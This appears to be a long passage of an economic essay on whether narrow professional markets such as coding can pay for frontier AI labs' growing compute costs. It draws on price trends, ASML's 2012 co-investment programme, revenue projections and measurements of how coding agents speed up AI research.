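The price of a fixed level of ability falls much faster than the price of any one product. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of reaching the same scores on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so a task that cost $10 would cost $1 to $2 a year later. The programming estimate is the least certain because it relies on only 21 price observations.

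Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest part of the fall in prices to better algorithms, and less of it to cheaper hardware or competition. This suggests that prices fell mostly because models became cheaper to run, which hurts the labs less than a price war would.

Customers also don't necessarily pay less when models get cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median list price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But the average price OpenRouter customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, because they moved to better models. The cost of running the most advanced models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as the models became larger and reasoned for longer. A lab can therefore keep its prices up as long as it has a better model to sell.

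### Competition from open-weight models

In July 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Harvey is adapting for legal work. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Fireworks, an American company, runs it on servers in the United States and doesn't store customers' data, which may reassure companies that would not send their data to China.

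Cursor, once one of Anthropic's two largest customers, has built its own Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. When Cursor's users choose Composer, the frontier labs receive nothing for those tokens. A cheaper model also helps Cursor undercut Claude Code.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that startups and large American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker as examples. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

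They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would protect some of the frontier labs' revenue. But they also want the United States to develop more open models. A good American open-weight model would put just as much pressure on prices, and companies that avoid Chinese models for security reasons could use it.

### Will customers pay more for the best model?

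Defenders of the narrow-revenue argument can reply that customers don't want cheap tokens, they want finished work. PitchBook makes this case for Anthropic, arguing that the price per token says little about the cost of a task, because an agent makes many calls and sometimes fails. If someone has to check every attempt, and the agent tries again after each failure, the average cost is

cost of a finished task = (cost of tokens + cost of checking) / chance of success

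Suppose a cheap model costs $1 in tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, while the best model costs $10 and succeeds 90% of the time. If checking each attempt takes $20 worth of a developer's time, a finished task costs $42 on average with the cheap model and about $33 with the best one, so the best model is worth using despite its higher token cost.

If automatic tests reduce the cost of checking to $2, a finished task costs $6 with the cheap model and $13 with the expensive one. Easy checking helped make programming the labs' first large market, but it also makes it easier for programmers to use cheaper models. The cheap model can also become the less expensive choice by improving. If it succeeds 80% of the time, a finished task costs $26 even with $20 of checking.

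Spending data from 2025 suggests that customers paid a large premium for closed models, which only their developers and approved partners can offer. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, at about six times the price of open ones, which implies about 96% of the spending. However, OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and the data predate Kimi K3.

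Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores. A 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis gives the same figure. Open models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% by December, partly because xAI released a popular closed model for coding. Customers may have avoided open models for reasons that test scores don't measure, such as privacy or poor customer support.

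Anthropic's history also supports the reply. In August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 cost about seven times as much per token as GPT-5 for some tasks, VentureBeat warned that customers might leave quickly. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $5 billion then, and Sacra estimates that it had reached about $80 billion by the end of October 2026. But Anthropic also released much better models over that period, so the growth doesn't show that customers would have kept paying seven times as much for Opus 4.

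Customers are less willing to pay for the best model. In Ramp's billing data for July 2026, posted by Willison, 28% of companies' Anthropic spending went to Opus 4.8, only 8% to the more powerful Fable 5, and 1% to the cheaper Haiku 4.5. Willison thinks Fable's cost made it less popular, though Mowshowitz also mentions problems with its data retention rules. Opus 5 came out only on July 24, so its 3.5% share is weak evidence of demand.

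Use on OpenRouter was similar. Programmers chose more capable models on average than people doing any other kind of work, but the models they used still scored well below the best available. Customers seem to pay a premium mainly for models that are good enough for difficult work, and a lab can lose that premium when a cheaper model becomes good enough too.

### How long must a lead last?

A lab has to recover the cost of developing a model before competition removes most of the profit. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month after running costs, so the lab needs ten months to recover its money. If a rival matches the model after six months and competition reduces the profit to $100 million a month, the lab will have recovered $3 billion and will need another 20 months to recover the remaining $2 billion. By then, customers will probably have moved to newer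 models.

Anthropic currently recovers its costs much faster than this. In the third quarter of 2026, it had roughly $9.8 billion left after serving customers and paying its other cash costs, and it spent about $7.4 billion on research compute. At that rate, it took just over two months to earn enough to cover the quarter's research compute. If rivals had forced it to halve its prices and usage had stayed the same, it would have taken about 17 months.

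AI models rarely keep a lead for long. In a June note, PitchBook put the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, at six to 12 months. On OpenRouter in 2025, the most used model typically stayed at the top for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February.

A lab can keep its customers when one of its models falls behind. New versions of Claude Sonnet mostly took usage from older versions of Sonnet, not from rivals' models. PitchBook argues that Claude Code is built so deeply into some companies' testing and compliance systems that they won't leave just because another model scores better. This gives Anthropic some time to catch up, but it protects prices less, since a customer can threaten to leave to negotiate a discount.

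The labs therefore have to keep paying for research to protect the revenue they already have. At the third quarter's level of usage, Anthropic could have cut its prices by about 14% before its customers stopped covering its research compute. If usage stopped growing, four more quarters of price cuts at the recent rate would use up almost all of that margin. OpenAI has no margin, because it already spends about twice what it earns.

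## Chipmaking as a precedent

Research costs in chipmaking have risen for decades, yet the companies that pay for the research sell to very few customers. If so few buyers can fund that research, perhaps a few customer groups can fund frontier AI. The closest parallel is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines the world's chipmakers use to print circuit patterns.

### How lithography works

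A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The chipmaker coats the wafer with a material that reacts to light, and a lithography machine projects a tiny pattern onto it. Chemicals wash away the parts the light changed, and other machines cut into the exposed silicon or add material there. The chipmaker repeats this for dozens of layers, then cuts the wafer into hundreds of chips.

Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines, so more transistors, the switches that do the computing, fit on each chip. ASML's older machines use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, while its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and its *Strategic report* names a single supplier for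 their optics, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT.

### What it costs to keep up with Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed roughly the same, research productivity, measured as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by the same factor.

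That is a fall of about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace. Researchers' pay has also risen, so the cost of research has grown faster than the number of researchers.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, so each doubling now adds far more transistors than the early ones did. That is a fair reason to doubt that researchers have become worse at finding ideas, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the research, which somebody still had to pay.

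Factories are expensive as well. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for firms such as Apple and Nvidia, can receive up to €5 billion in state aid for a German subsidiary that is building a factory in Dresden to make fairly old types of chip. TSMC's subsidiary in Arizona can receive up to $6.6 billion in American government funding and $5 billion in loans. Because governments pay part of the cost of chipmaking, it is an imperfect test of what customers and investors can fund alone.

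### ASML's 2012 co-investment programme

In July 2012, ASML (2012) invited its largest customers to buy its shares and help pay for its research. The money would fund a new generation of EUV machines and equipment for 450-millimetre wafers, which would hold about twice as many chips as the standard 300-millimetre ones. Both projects were due in the second half of the decade.

Intel joined first. ASML announced TSMC's participation in early August, and ASML completed the programme three weeks later with Samsung.

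| Customer | Research funding over five years | Stake in ASML | Price of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | €829 million | 15% | about €2.5 billion |
| TSMC | €276 million | 5% | €838 million |
| Samsung | €276 million | 3% | €503 million |
| Total | €1.38 billion | 23% | €3.85 billion |

Only the money in the first column paid for research. ASML passed the €3.85 billion on to its other shareholders and reduced the number of shares they held, so the total number of shares stayed the same. The customers' shares carried no votes except in unusual circumstances, which kept Intel from steering a company that also supplied its rivals. Intel also promised to order some of the new machines in advance.

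Any chipmaker could buy the resulting technology, including those that had not helped fund the research. Companies usually have little reason to fund research that helps their competitors. Intel's shares in ASML partly solved this problem, because Intel would gain whenever ASML made money selling a machine to a rival.

EUV arrived roughly on time. ASML shipped the first EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, six years after the programme began. *Chip machinery maker ASML steps up R&D expenditure* (DutchNews, October 2017) reported that ASML had sold six EUV machines that year and had orders for 23 more advanced ones at €100 million each. Those orders were worth €2.3 billion, far more than the customers' total research commitment.

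Customers who fund research can still choose the wrong technology, and the larger wafers did not work out as planned. Intel had hoped for prototype equipment by 2015, but the largest wafers in TSMC's list of its factories for 2025 are still 12 inches (300 millimetres) across. Intel had set aside €553 million for the larger wafers, so at least 40% of the research money the three customers promised was meant for a technology that TSMC still doesn't use.

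The programme also covered only part of ASML's research. If the customers paid in equal yearly amounts, they contributed €276 million a year. ASML's *Integrated Report 2017* puts research spending at between €1.07 billion and €1.26 billion a year from 2015 to 2017, so the programme would have covered about a quarter. ASML funded the rest mainly by selling and servicing machines, often for the same customers.

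By 2025, ASML could easily pay for research out of its sales. Its *Financial performance* reports revenue of €32.7 billion, of which €16.0 billion was left after production, sales and administration costs. ASML spent €4.7 billion of that on research, over four times as much as in 2015. It had about €3.40 available for every €1 it spent on research. On a rough comparison, Anthropic had about $1.30 for every $1 it spent on research compute in the third quarter of 2026.

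### Few buyers, billions of users

Both ASML and TSMC rely on their largest customers more than Anthropic does.

| Company and period | Largest customer's share of revenue | Two largest | Wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2025 | 23.9% | 38.0% | not published |
| TSMC, 2025 | 19% | 36% | 78% from ten customers |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | 10% or less | 20% or less | about 25% from five customers |

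TSMC's ten largest customers supplied 70% of its revenue in 2023 and 78% in 2025, when its other 524 customers supplied the rest. Both companies have funded expensive research for years while relying on a few customers for much of their revenue, which supports the argument that a few high-paying customer groups could fund frontier AI development.

But these customers buy chips and machines only because their own customers want phones, computers and cars. This is derived demand, and in chipmaking the chain is long. When someone buys a phone, the phone company orders chips from TSMC, TSMC orders machines from ASML, and ASML orders mirrors from Zeiss. In 2025, smartphones accounted for 29% of TSMC's revenue. Another 58% came from what it calls high-performance computing, which includes servers, PCs, tablets and game consoles. TSMC says its part of the industry is "tightly correlated" with the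 health of these markets.

High research costs are affordable when they are spread over many users. The €1.38 billion that ASML's customers committed comes to €1.38 per phone across a billion phones, but it would be €138 per phone across ten million. Factories also depend on high volume, because most of their costs stay the same when they run at half capacity.

A critic of the narrow-revenue argument can also cite chipmaking, because the market for chips grew as the research became harder. ASML has few customers, but the electronics that depend on its machines are everywhere. In the early 1970s, when hardly any household had a computer, the industry could double the density of its chips with less than an eighteenth of the researchers it needs today. Narrow demand may have been enough to fund only the cheap early stages, with mass adoption paying for the expensive later ones.

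However, chips could improve before electronics had finished spreading. Buyers of each generation of chips paid for work on the next, while many offices and factories were still learning to use computers. People also bought phones without knowing anything about lithography. Very few factories adopted EUV, but they were enough to bring its benefits to phone buyers around the world.

More recent growth in the chip industry is weaker evidence for either side, because much of it comes from AI. TSMC doesn't name its customers, but The Asia Business Daily's *Driven by Surging Demand for AI GPUs* (2026) identifies the largest as Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. TSMC reports that this customer's spending rose from NT$352 billion (New Taiwan dollars) in 2024 to NT$727 billion in 2025. That increase made up 41% of TSMC's growth. The second-largest customer's spending rose by only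 3%.

Some of the money spent on those AI chips comes from the labs' investors, so it would be circular to cite TSMC's recent growth as proof that AI can pay for itself. TSMC warns that its sales could vary a lot if its customers' growth, particularly in AI, proves unsustainable.

### Who pays a software company's token bill?

The labs' revenue comes through the same kind of chain. For example, a company might sell payroll software to 10,000 restaurants for $1,000 a year each and spend $600,000 of that $10 million on tokens. It would spend $400,000 of this on coding agents for its programmers and $200,000 on an AI assistant in the product that helps managers plan shifts.

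In both cases the money comes from restaurants, and ultimately from people eating out. But if managers ignore the assistant, the company can remove it and save $200,000. The programmers would keep using their coding agents, because the restaurants would still need payroll software.

The payroll company could still spend two thirds as much on tokens if its customers never used AI. Harvey, the legal AI company, would spend almost nothing in that case, because lawyers pay it specifically for AI. A lab's revenue depends on diffusion to the extent that its customers resemble Harvey more than the payroll company's programming team.

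By this test, a large part of Anthropic's revenue doesn't yet depend on final customers adopting AI, since coding probably supplies about half of it. The part that doesn't depend on them is smaller than coding's share, because some programmers use coding agents to build AI products and would have less work if nobody wanted those products.

This makes the labs less dependent on new consumer purchases than chipmakers were. A phone company earned nothing from a better chip until it persuaded people to buy a new phone. The restaurants don't have to buy anything new, but that also means they may not pay any more than before. The payroll company then has to find the $400,000 in its own budget, perhaps by hiring fewer programmers, or else improve its software enough to attract more restaurants or justify a higher price.

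### Where the comparison fails

Chipmaking shows that concentrated demand can support rising costs over decades, but AI labs' costs have been rising many times faster, and their customers' spending would have to grow as quickly. ASML's research spending grew by about 16% a year between 2015 and 2025, while OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. In a typical month of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more on compute than Intel, TSMC and Samsung had promised ASML for five years of research.

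ASML also sells machines that take a long time to build, so customers order well ahead. Its unfilled orders at the end of 2025 came to €38.8 billion, or about 14 months of sales, while Anthropic's contracts guarantee less than 11 weeks of revenue. Cursor and Harvey could also download an open-weight model and adapt it, an option chipmakers don't have with EUV machines.

Selling tokens has one advantage over selling machines because customers use tokens up. Suppose a chipmaker owns 100 machines that each last ten years. It buys ten a year as replacements, plus another ten if it is expanding by 10% a year. If its sales stop growing, it needs only the ten replacements, so its orders fall by half. A software company whose sales stop growing can keep using the same number of tokens every month.

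ASML's lack of competition matters more. Chipmakers that wanted EUV had only one supplier to support, and they could wait six years because nobody else was going to deliver it sooner. A company that wants a better AI model can wait for whichever lab releases one first, so it has little reason to pay for any particular lab's research. Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic, come closest to Intel's role, but they also compete with Anthropic. ASML can charge enough to cover its research several times over, but a lab with close rivals may not be able to.

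AI may also help to improve itself. Chip research benefits from better computers, and ASML uses AI in its own research. In 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in the French AI lab Mistral, partly to explore more ways to use AI in that research. Even so, the chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers to maintain the same pace of improvement. If AI systems can do most of the work of developing their successors, the labs may not need a similar increase in staff, though they would still have to pay for compute.

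## How far narrow markets can grow

Anthropic's customers can pay for its compute now. The fourth premise of the narrow-revenue argument is that their spending can keep growing as fast as Anthropic's compute costs.

### How large are the markets?

Professionals' earnings are a useful starting point because companies will rarely pay more for AI than for people to do the same work.

| Market | Rough size per year | 10% of that |
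|---|---|---|
| Software developers' pay | $1.5 trillion | $150 billion |
| Legal services | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Financial analysis and underwriting | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Pharmaceutical research | $300 billion | $30 billion |
| Total | $3.3 trillion | $330 billion |
| Enterprise software (overlaps with developers' pay) | $1.5 trillion | $150 billion |

Only the enterprise software figure comes from a published estimate, by Ben Bajarin, which Fried quotes. The others are order-of-magnitude guesses based on 30 million developers who cost $50,000 each, 5 million analysts and underwriters who cost $100,000 each, and round numbers for the world's legal fees and drug research budgets. The total excludes enterprise software because software companies pay their developers out of software sales.

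The 10% column is already ambitious. Claude Code adds at most about 10% to the cost of a developer for the heaviest 5% of users, and less than 2% for the average user. To bring in $330 billion, these professions would have to spend as much on AI, relative to their pay, as the heaviest Claude Code users do today. That would be about two and a half times the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, which was about $130 billion.

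Office work as a whole is a far bigger market. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates that people who could do their jobs from home earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. They earn about $7.4 trillion in the United States, which has a quarter of the world economy, so scaling up gives roughly $30 trillion. Erdil reduces this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. A tenth of that would be $2 trillion a year, but to earn it, a lab would have to sell to nearly every kind of office, which is no longer a narrow market.

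### Why a wage bill is not a revenue forecast

Anthropic reportedly planned to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible sale, exceeds $30 trillion. According to *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026), the company based the figure on the value of all the work its models could do. Critics pointed out that the figure is almost as large as the American economy. In 2019, Uber similarly put its market at $6 trillion by counting the world's travel by private car and public transport.

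Suppose a company pays its developers $10 million a year to build 100 software features. Coding agents halve the labour each feature needs, which saves the company $5 million. If a lab charged $5 million for the agents, the company would gain nothing by using them. If the lab charged $2 million, the company would keep $3 million of the saving. If a rival offered a model that could do the same work for $500,000, the lab would have to charge about that much, or 5% of the original wage bill.

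But cheaper software may also lead the company to order more of it. Each feature now costs $55,000, made up of $50,000 in wages and $5,000 in tokens. If the company orders 200 features instead of 100, it spends $1 million on tokens and still pays its developers $10 million. The lab's revenue has doubled without any developer losing work. The current wage bill is therefore not a strict ceiling either, at least in programming. Demand for legal work has less room to grow, since a company has only so many contracts to review.

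Alex Brunicki, an investor quoted by Nolan, expects professional investors to build their own forecasts and focus more on nearer-term targets, such as Anthropic's reported goal of close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade.

### A projection for one lab

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute, up from 48% a quarter earlier. That 58% is equivalent to about $39 billion a year. For that share to stay at 58%, revenue has to grow as fast as compute spending.

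When compute spending doubles every year, the revenue needed goes from $68 billion to $136 billion, $272 billion, $544 billion and $1,088 billion, and passes $1.5 trillion during the fifth year. When it triples, the revenue needed goes to $204 billion and $612 billion, and passes $1.5 trillion before the end of the third year. In general, the number of years until a lab needs revenue M is

t = ln(M / $68 billion) / ln(g)

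where g is the yearly growth factor, such as 2 for doubling.

Recent growth has been even faster. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has quadrupled each year since 2023, when it was $433 million, and that OpenAI's has tripled each year.

A single lab would also have to share the market. You and Bye report that Anthropic's run rate in July was $65 billion, about a third of the nearly $200 billion a year that the research newsletter Exponential View estimates for all generative AI. The table shows how long Anthropic's revenue could keep pace with compute, counting from mid-August 2026, the middle of the third quarter.

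| Most that Anthropic could earn in a year | Compute spending doubles yearly | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion (as much as all enterprise software) | 4.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| $500 billion (a third of that) | 2.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| $110 billion (a third of the $330 billion) | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |

The limit in the first row is extremely generous, since companies would still need databases and payroll systems. Even so, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would reach it in about two years if Anthropic's revenue quadrupled each year and OpenAI's tripled.

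Changing compute's share of revenue makes little difference. Even if Anthropic could spend 80% of its revenue on compute instead of 58%, it could keep tripling its compute spending for only three or four more months. Outside money helps more. If investors and lenders paid for half the compute, the lab could keep doubling its spending for an extra year, or quadrupling it for an extra six months. Dina describes another chip-leasing deal like the one with AI XPV Platform, worth $63 billion, with deliveries from 2027. But Anthropic still has to make the lease payments, so leasing mostly gives its revenue time to catch up.

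Anthropic's signed contracts provide a check on these growth rates. The $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026 is roughly consistent with compute spending growing 2.3-fold a year. The amounts due after that, through the end of 2030, average only about $116 billion a year, or 58% of the $200 billion sales target that Nolan reports.

So far, Anthropic has committed to compute spending that a business three times its present size could pay for. It will probably sign more contracts. In December 2025 it told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers before 2029, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！*. By September 2026 its announced deals were worth up to $517 billion over about ten years. Anthropic warns in its filing that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*.

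### Spending more and computing more

A lab's computing power grows faster than its spending because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. A lab that doubles its spending in a year therefore gets about 2.6 times the computing power, and one that wants four times the computing power must spend about 3.1 times as much.

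A lab that scales more slowly ends up with more computing power when it reaches the limit of its market, because chips have more time to improve. In the first row of the projection, compute spending grows 22-fold whichever growth rate the lab chooses. If the lab doubles its spending every year, this takes four and a half years, and its computing power grows about 70-fold. If it quadruples its spending every year, this takes just over two years, and its computing power grows only about 40-fold.

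Labs that rent their chips don't always benefit from these improvements immediately. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in 2026 because supply was short.

The supply of compute could also stop the growth before revenue does. Anthropic and OpenAI used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they started at 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the industry did too, and Epoch AI calculates that the industry's capital spending would then have to more than double every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth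 would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### What the revenue trends predicted

The combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years. They call this an unreasonable forecast, but the calculation implies that either growth will slow within six years or AI will transform the economy.

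Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends a trend of the labs' revenue tripling each year and finds that revenue would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. By then, hardware for the largest training runs would cost about $200 billion, so revenue could match the investment needed to keep scaling until the end of the decade. But the training cost of leading models has grown only about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the labs' total compute bills, which also cover experiments and serving customers. The projection also assumes that AI will be able to speed up a meaningful share of remote work, well beyond programming.

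Forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low. Before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Epoch AI fitted trends to both companies' past revenue and compared those trends with the revenue the companies reportedly expected.

| Forecast | Growth over the whole of 2026 | Run-rate growth so far |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend for Anthropic | 10-fold | about 9-fold in ten months |
| Anthropic's own projection | 4-fold or less | about 9-fold in ten months |
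| Past trend for OpenAI | 3.4-fold | about 2.5-fold in nine months |
| OpenAI's own budget | about 2.2-fold | about 2.5-fold in nine months |

Extending the trend predicted growth more accurately than the companies' forecasts did, even though Epoch AI had found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year. OpenAI's growth was almost exactly on trend until September, but its run rate then barely changed for two months.

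By autumn, some investors had set their expectations too high, thinking Anthropic's run rate would be far above $100 billion by the end of the year. In mid-October, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the run rate at about $74 billion, 虎嗅网 reports, although Anthropic still expected to reach $110 billion by year-end. To get there from the $81 billion it had reached by October 31, Anthropic would have to grow 36% in two months, compared with about 25% in the previous three.

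Blodget (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that Anthropic barely grew between July and September. The run-rate figures partly support this. A $65 billion run rate in July means about $5.4 billion of revenue that month, which leaves an average of $5.8 billion a month for August and September. But the run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, or almost $6.8 billion a month, so growth had picked up again.

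SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) uses Ramp billing data from more than 85,000 American businesses and reports that spending by the heaviest AI users peaked in July. This could be an early sign that narrow markets are filling up, or it could reflect summer holidays and price cuts. If Anthropic's revenue keeps rising while spending by its heaviest users stays flat, its growth must be coming from a wider group of customers.

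You and Bye consider whether the jump in 2026 was a one-off. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, then threefold in 2024. If coding agents caused a similar spurt, growth will slow until models become good enough for another large set of tasks, such as big software projects or most office work.

### When does revenue have to broaden?

If the labs can capture only about 10% of pay in software, law, finance and drug research, Anthropic's share of that money would run out by mid-2027, even if its compute spending only doubles each year. If customers in these fields paid the labs $1.5 trillion, nearly half of what they now spend on this work, it would run out between early 2028 and mid-2029. Anthropic's revenue from outside these fields would delay these dates a little.

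On one reading, the dependence claim therefore applies to the labs again within about three years, because only the wider economy can pay for further scaling. Erdil holds a similar view. He expects progress to accelerate only after AI has automated much of the economy, and he cites the internet as a warning about extrapolating revenue. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. After inflation, it has doubled at most twice since then. In April 2025, Erdil said he would be surprised if AI revenue doubled every year for the next eight years. It has grown much faster than that so far, but most of the eight years remain.

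The other reading is that revenue from narrow markets has to last only until AI can do most AI research. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing this way and describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop" on self-improvement. Rijo reports that in November Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress.

Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that this happens by the end of 2028. Anthropic would by then need annual revenue of about $350 billion if its compute spending doubled every year, $930 billion if it tripled and $1.8 trillion if it quadrupled. The lowest figure is possible without broad adoption, but only if AI agents do a large part of the work in these professions and Anthropic keeps a good share of the market. The highest is more than companies now spend on all enterprise software. So even with automation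 by 2028, narrow markets probably can't support the recent pace of scaling without a lot of outside money.

A later date makes the problem much worse. If automation takes until the end of 2030, even doubling requires $1.4 trillion.

The two readings also differ on whether automated research would still need rapidly growing compute. If automated researchers could improve models mainly by finding better algorithms, a lab with such researchers could let its spending level off. Erdil doubts this because researchers also need compute for experiments and data from the real world. He gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubles. If he is right, labs that automate research would still face rising compute bills and need revenue from the wider economy to pay them.

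## From coding products to automated AI research

The fifth premise of the narrow-revenue argument is that the compute the labs buy makes AI more capable even if most of the economy never uses it. The main reason to believe this is that the labs' researchers build the next model with the same coding agents that programmers pay for.

### Which research steps do coding customers pay for?

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training text contained fewer near-identical pages. The researcher has to pick this idea over dozens of others and design a fair test, such as training two small models that differ only in their training text. Someone then has to write a program that removes the near-duplicates, start both training runs and restart them if a chip fails. If the model trained without the near-duplicates scores 1% higher, the researcher has to decide whether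 the gain is real or luck, and whether a much larger model would benefit too.

| Research step | In the example | What a coding customer pays for | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Pick duplicates over other ideas | Very little, because managers usually decide what to build | Small |
| Design an experiment | Train two models with one difference | Planning a change to a large program | Partial |
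| Write the code | Write a program that removes duplicates | The same skill | Nearly complete |
| Run it | Start and watch two training runs | Running tests, watching servers, fixing crashes | Large |
| Interpret the result | Decide whether 1% is luck | Finding out why a test failed, analysing data | Partial |

The last column is a rough judgement, but OpenAI's internal data fits it fairly well. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, classifies by type of work the tokens that coding agents produced for the company's research organisation. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of tokens.

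Because of this overlap, customers largely pay to develop a tool that the lab can use in its own research. A better coding agent brings in more revenue and also helps researchers find bugs in training runs. Advertising revenue would buy just as much compute, but a better advertising system wouldn't help researchers find those bugs.

Speeding up only some steps limits the overall gain, though. If writing and running code takes 60% of a project, and agents make that part ten times faster, the project takes 40% + 6% = 46% of the original time, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if agents did the coding instantly, research would go only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still need 40% of the original time to choose, design and interpret experiments.

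### How much the labs use their own agents

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of tokens a day at API prices, about 46 times the $13 daily average for a developer using Claude Code. At $600 a day, usage over 20 working days comes to $12,000, eight times what the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users cost their employers in a month. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers used more than $7,000 a day.

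This use was growing extremely fast. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson and Yafah Edelman fitted growth rates that could change at certain dates. The monthly doubling describes only the most recent period. Willison describes OpenAI's chart as rising to about $50 a day by April and $150 by June, staying level into July, then climbing to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, use may grow in bursts when better models arrive rather than steadily.

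Researchers' token use can't keep doubling every month for long. In a group of 1,000 researchers with OpenAI's spending pattern, 100 use at least $7,000 of tokens a day at API prices and another 400 use at least $600, for a total of at least $940,000 a day, or $235 million over a year of 250 working days. After six more doublings, that would be $15 billion a year, or 30% of OpenAI's run-rate revenue. Serving those tokens costs OpenAI less than the API price, but it would still take chips away from customers and training.

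Researchers have also increased their use of Codex faster than other staff. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median token output in research was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in legal work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examined Codex use inside and outside OpenAI and found that outside organisations were also moving toward agents, but more slowly and unevenly.

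Tokens and working hours measure effort better than progress. By August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. A night an agent spends on a hopeless approach adds as much to that figure as a night it spends finding a serious bug.

Anthropic's figures have a similar weakness, because they do not show how much sooner a better model arrives. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. CNA's *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (September 2026) reports that Claude was leading about a quarter of the work on Anthropic's next models.

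### Is research actually getting faster?

The best evidence comes from METR, which earlier tested how coding tools affect experienced developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with its staff. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before.

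Scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

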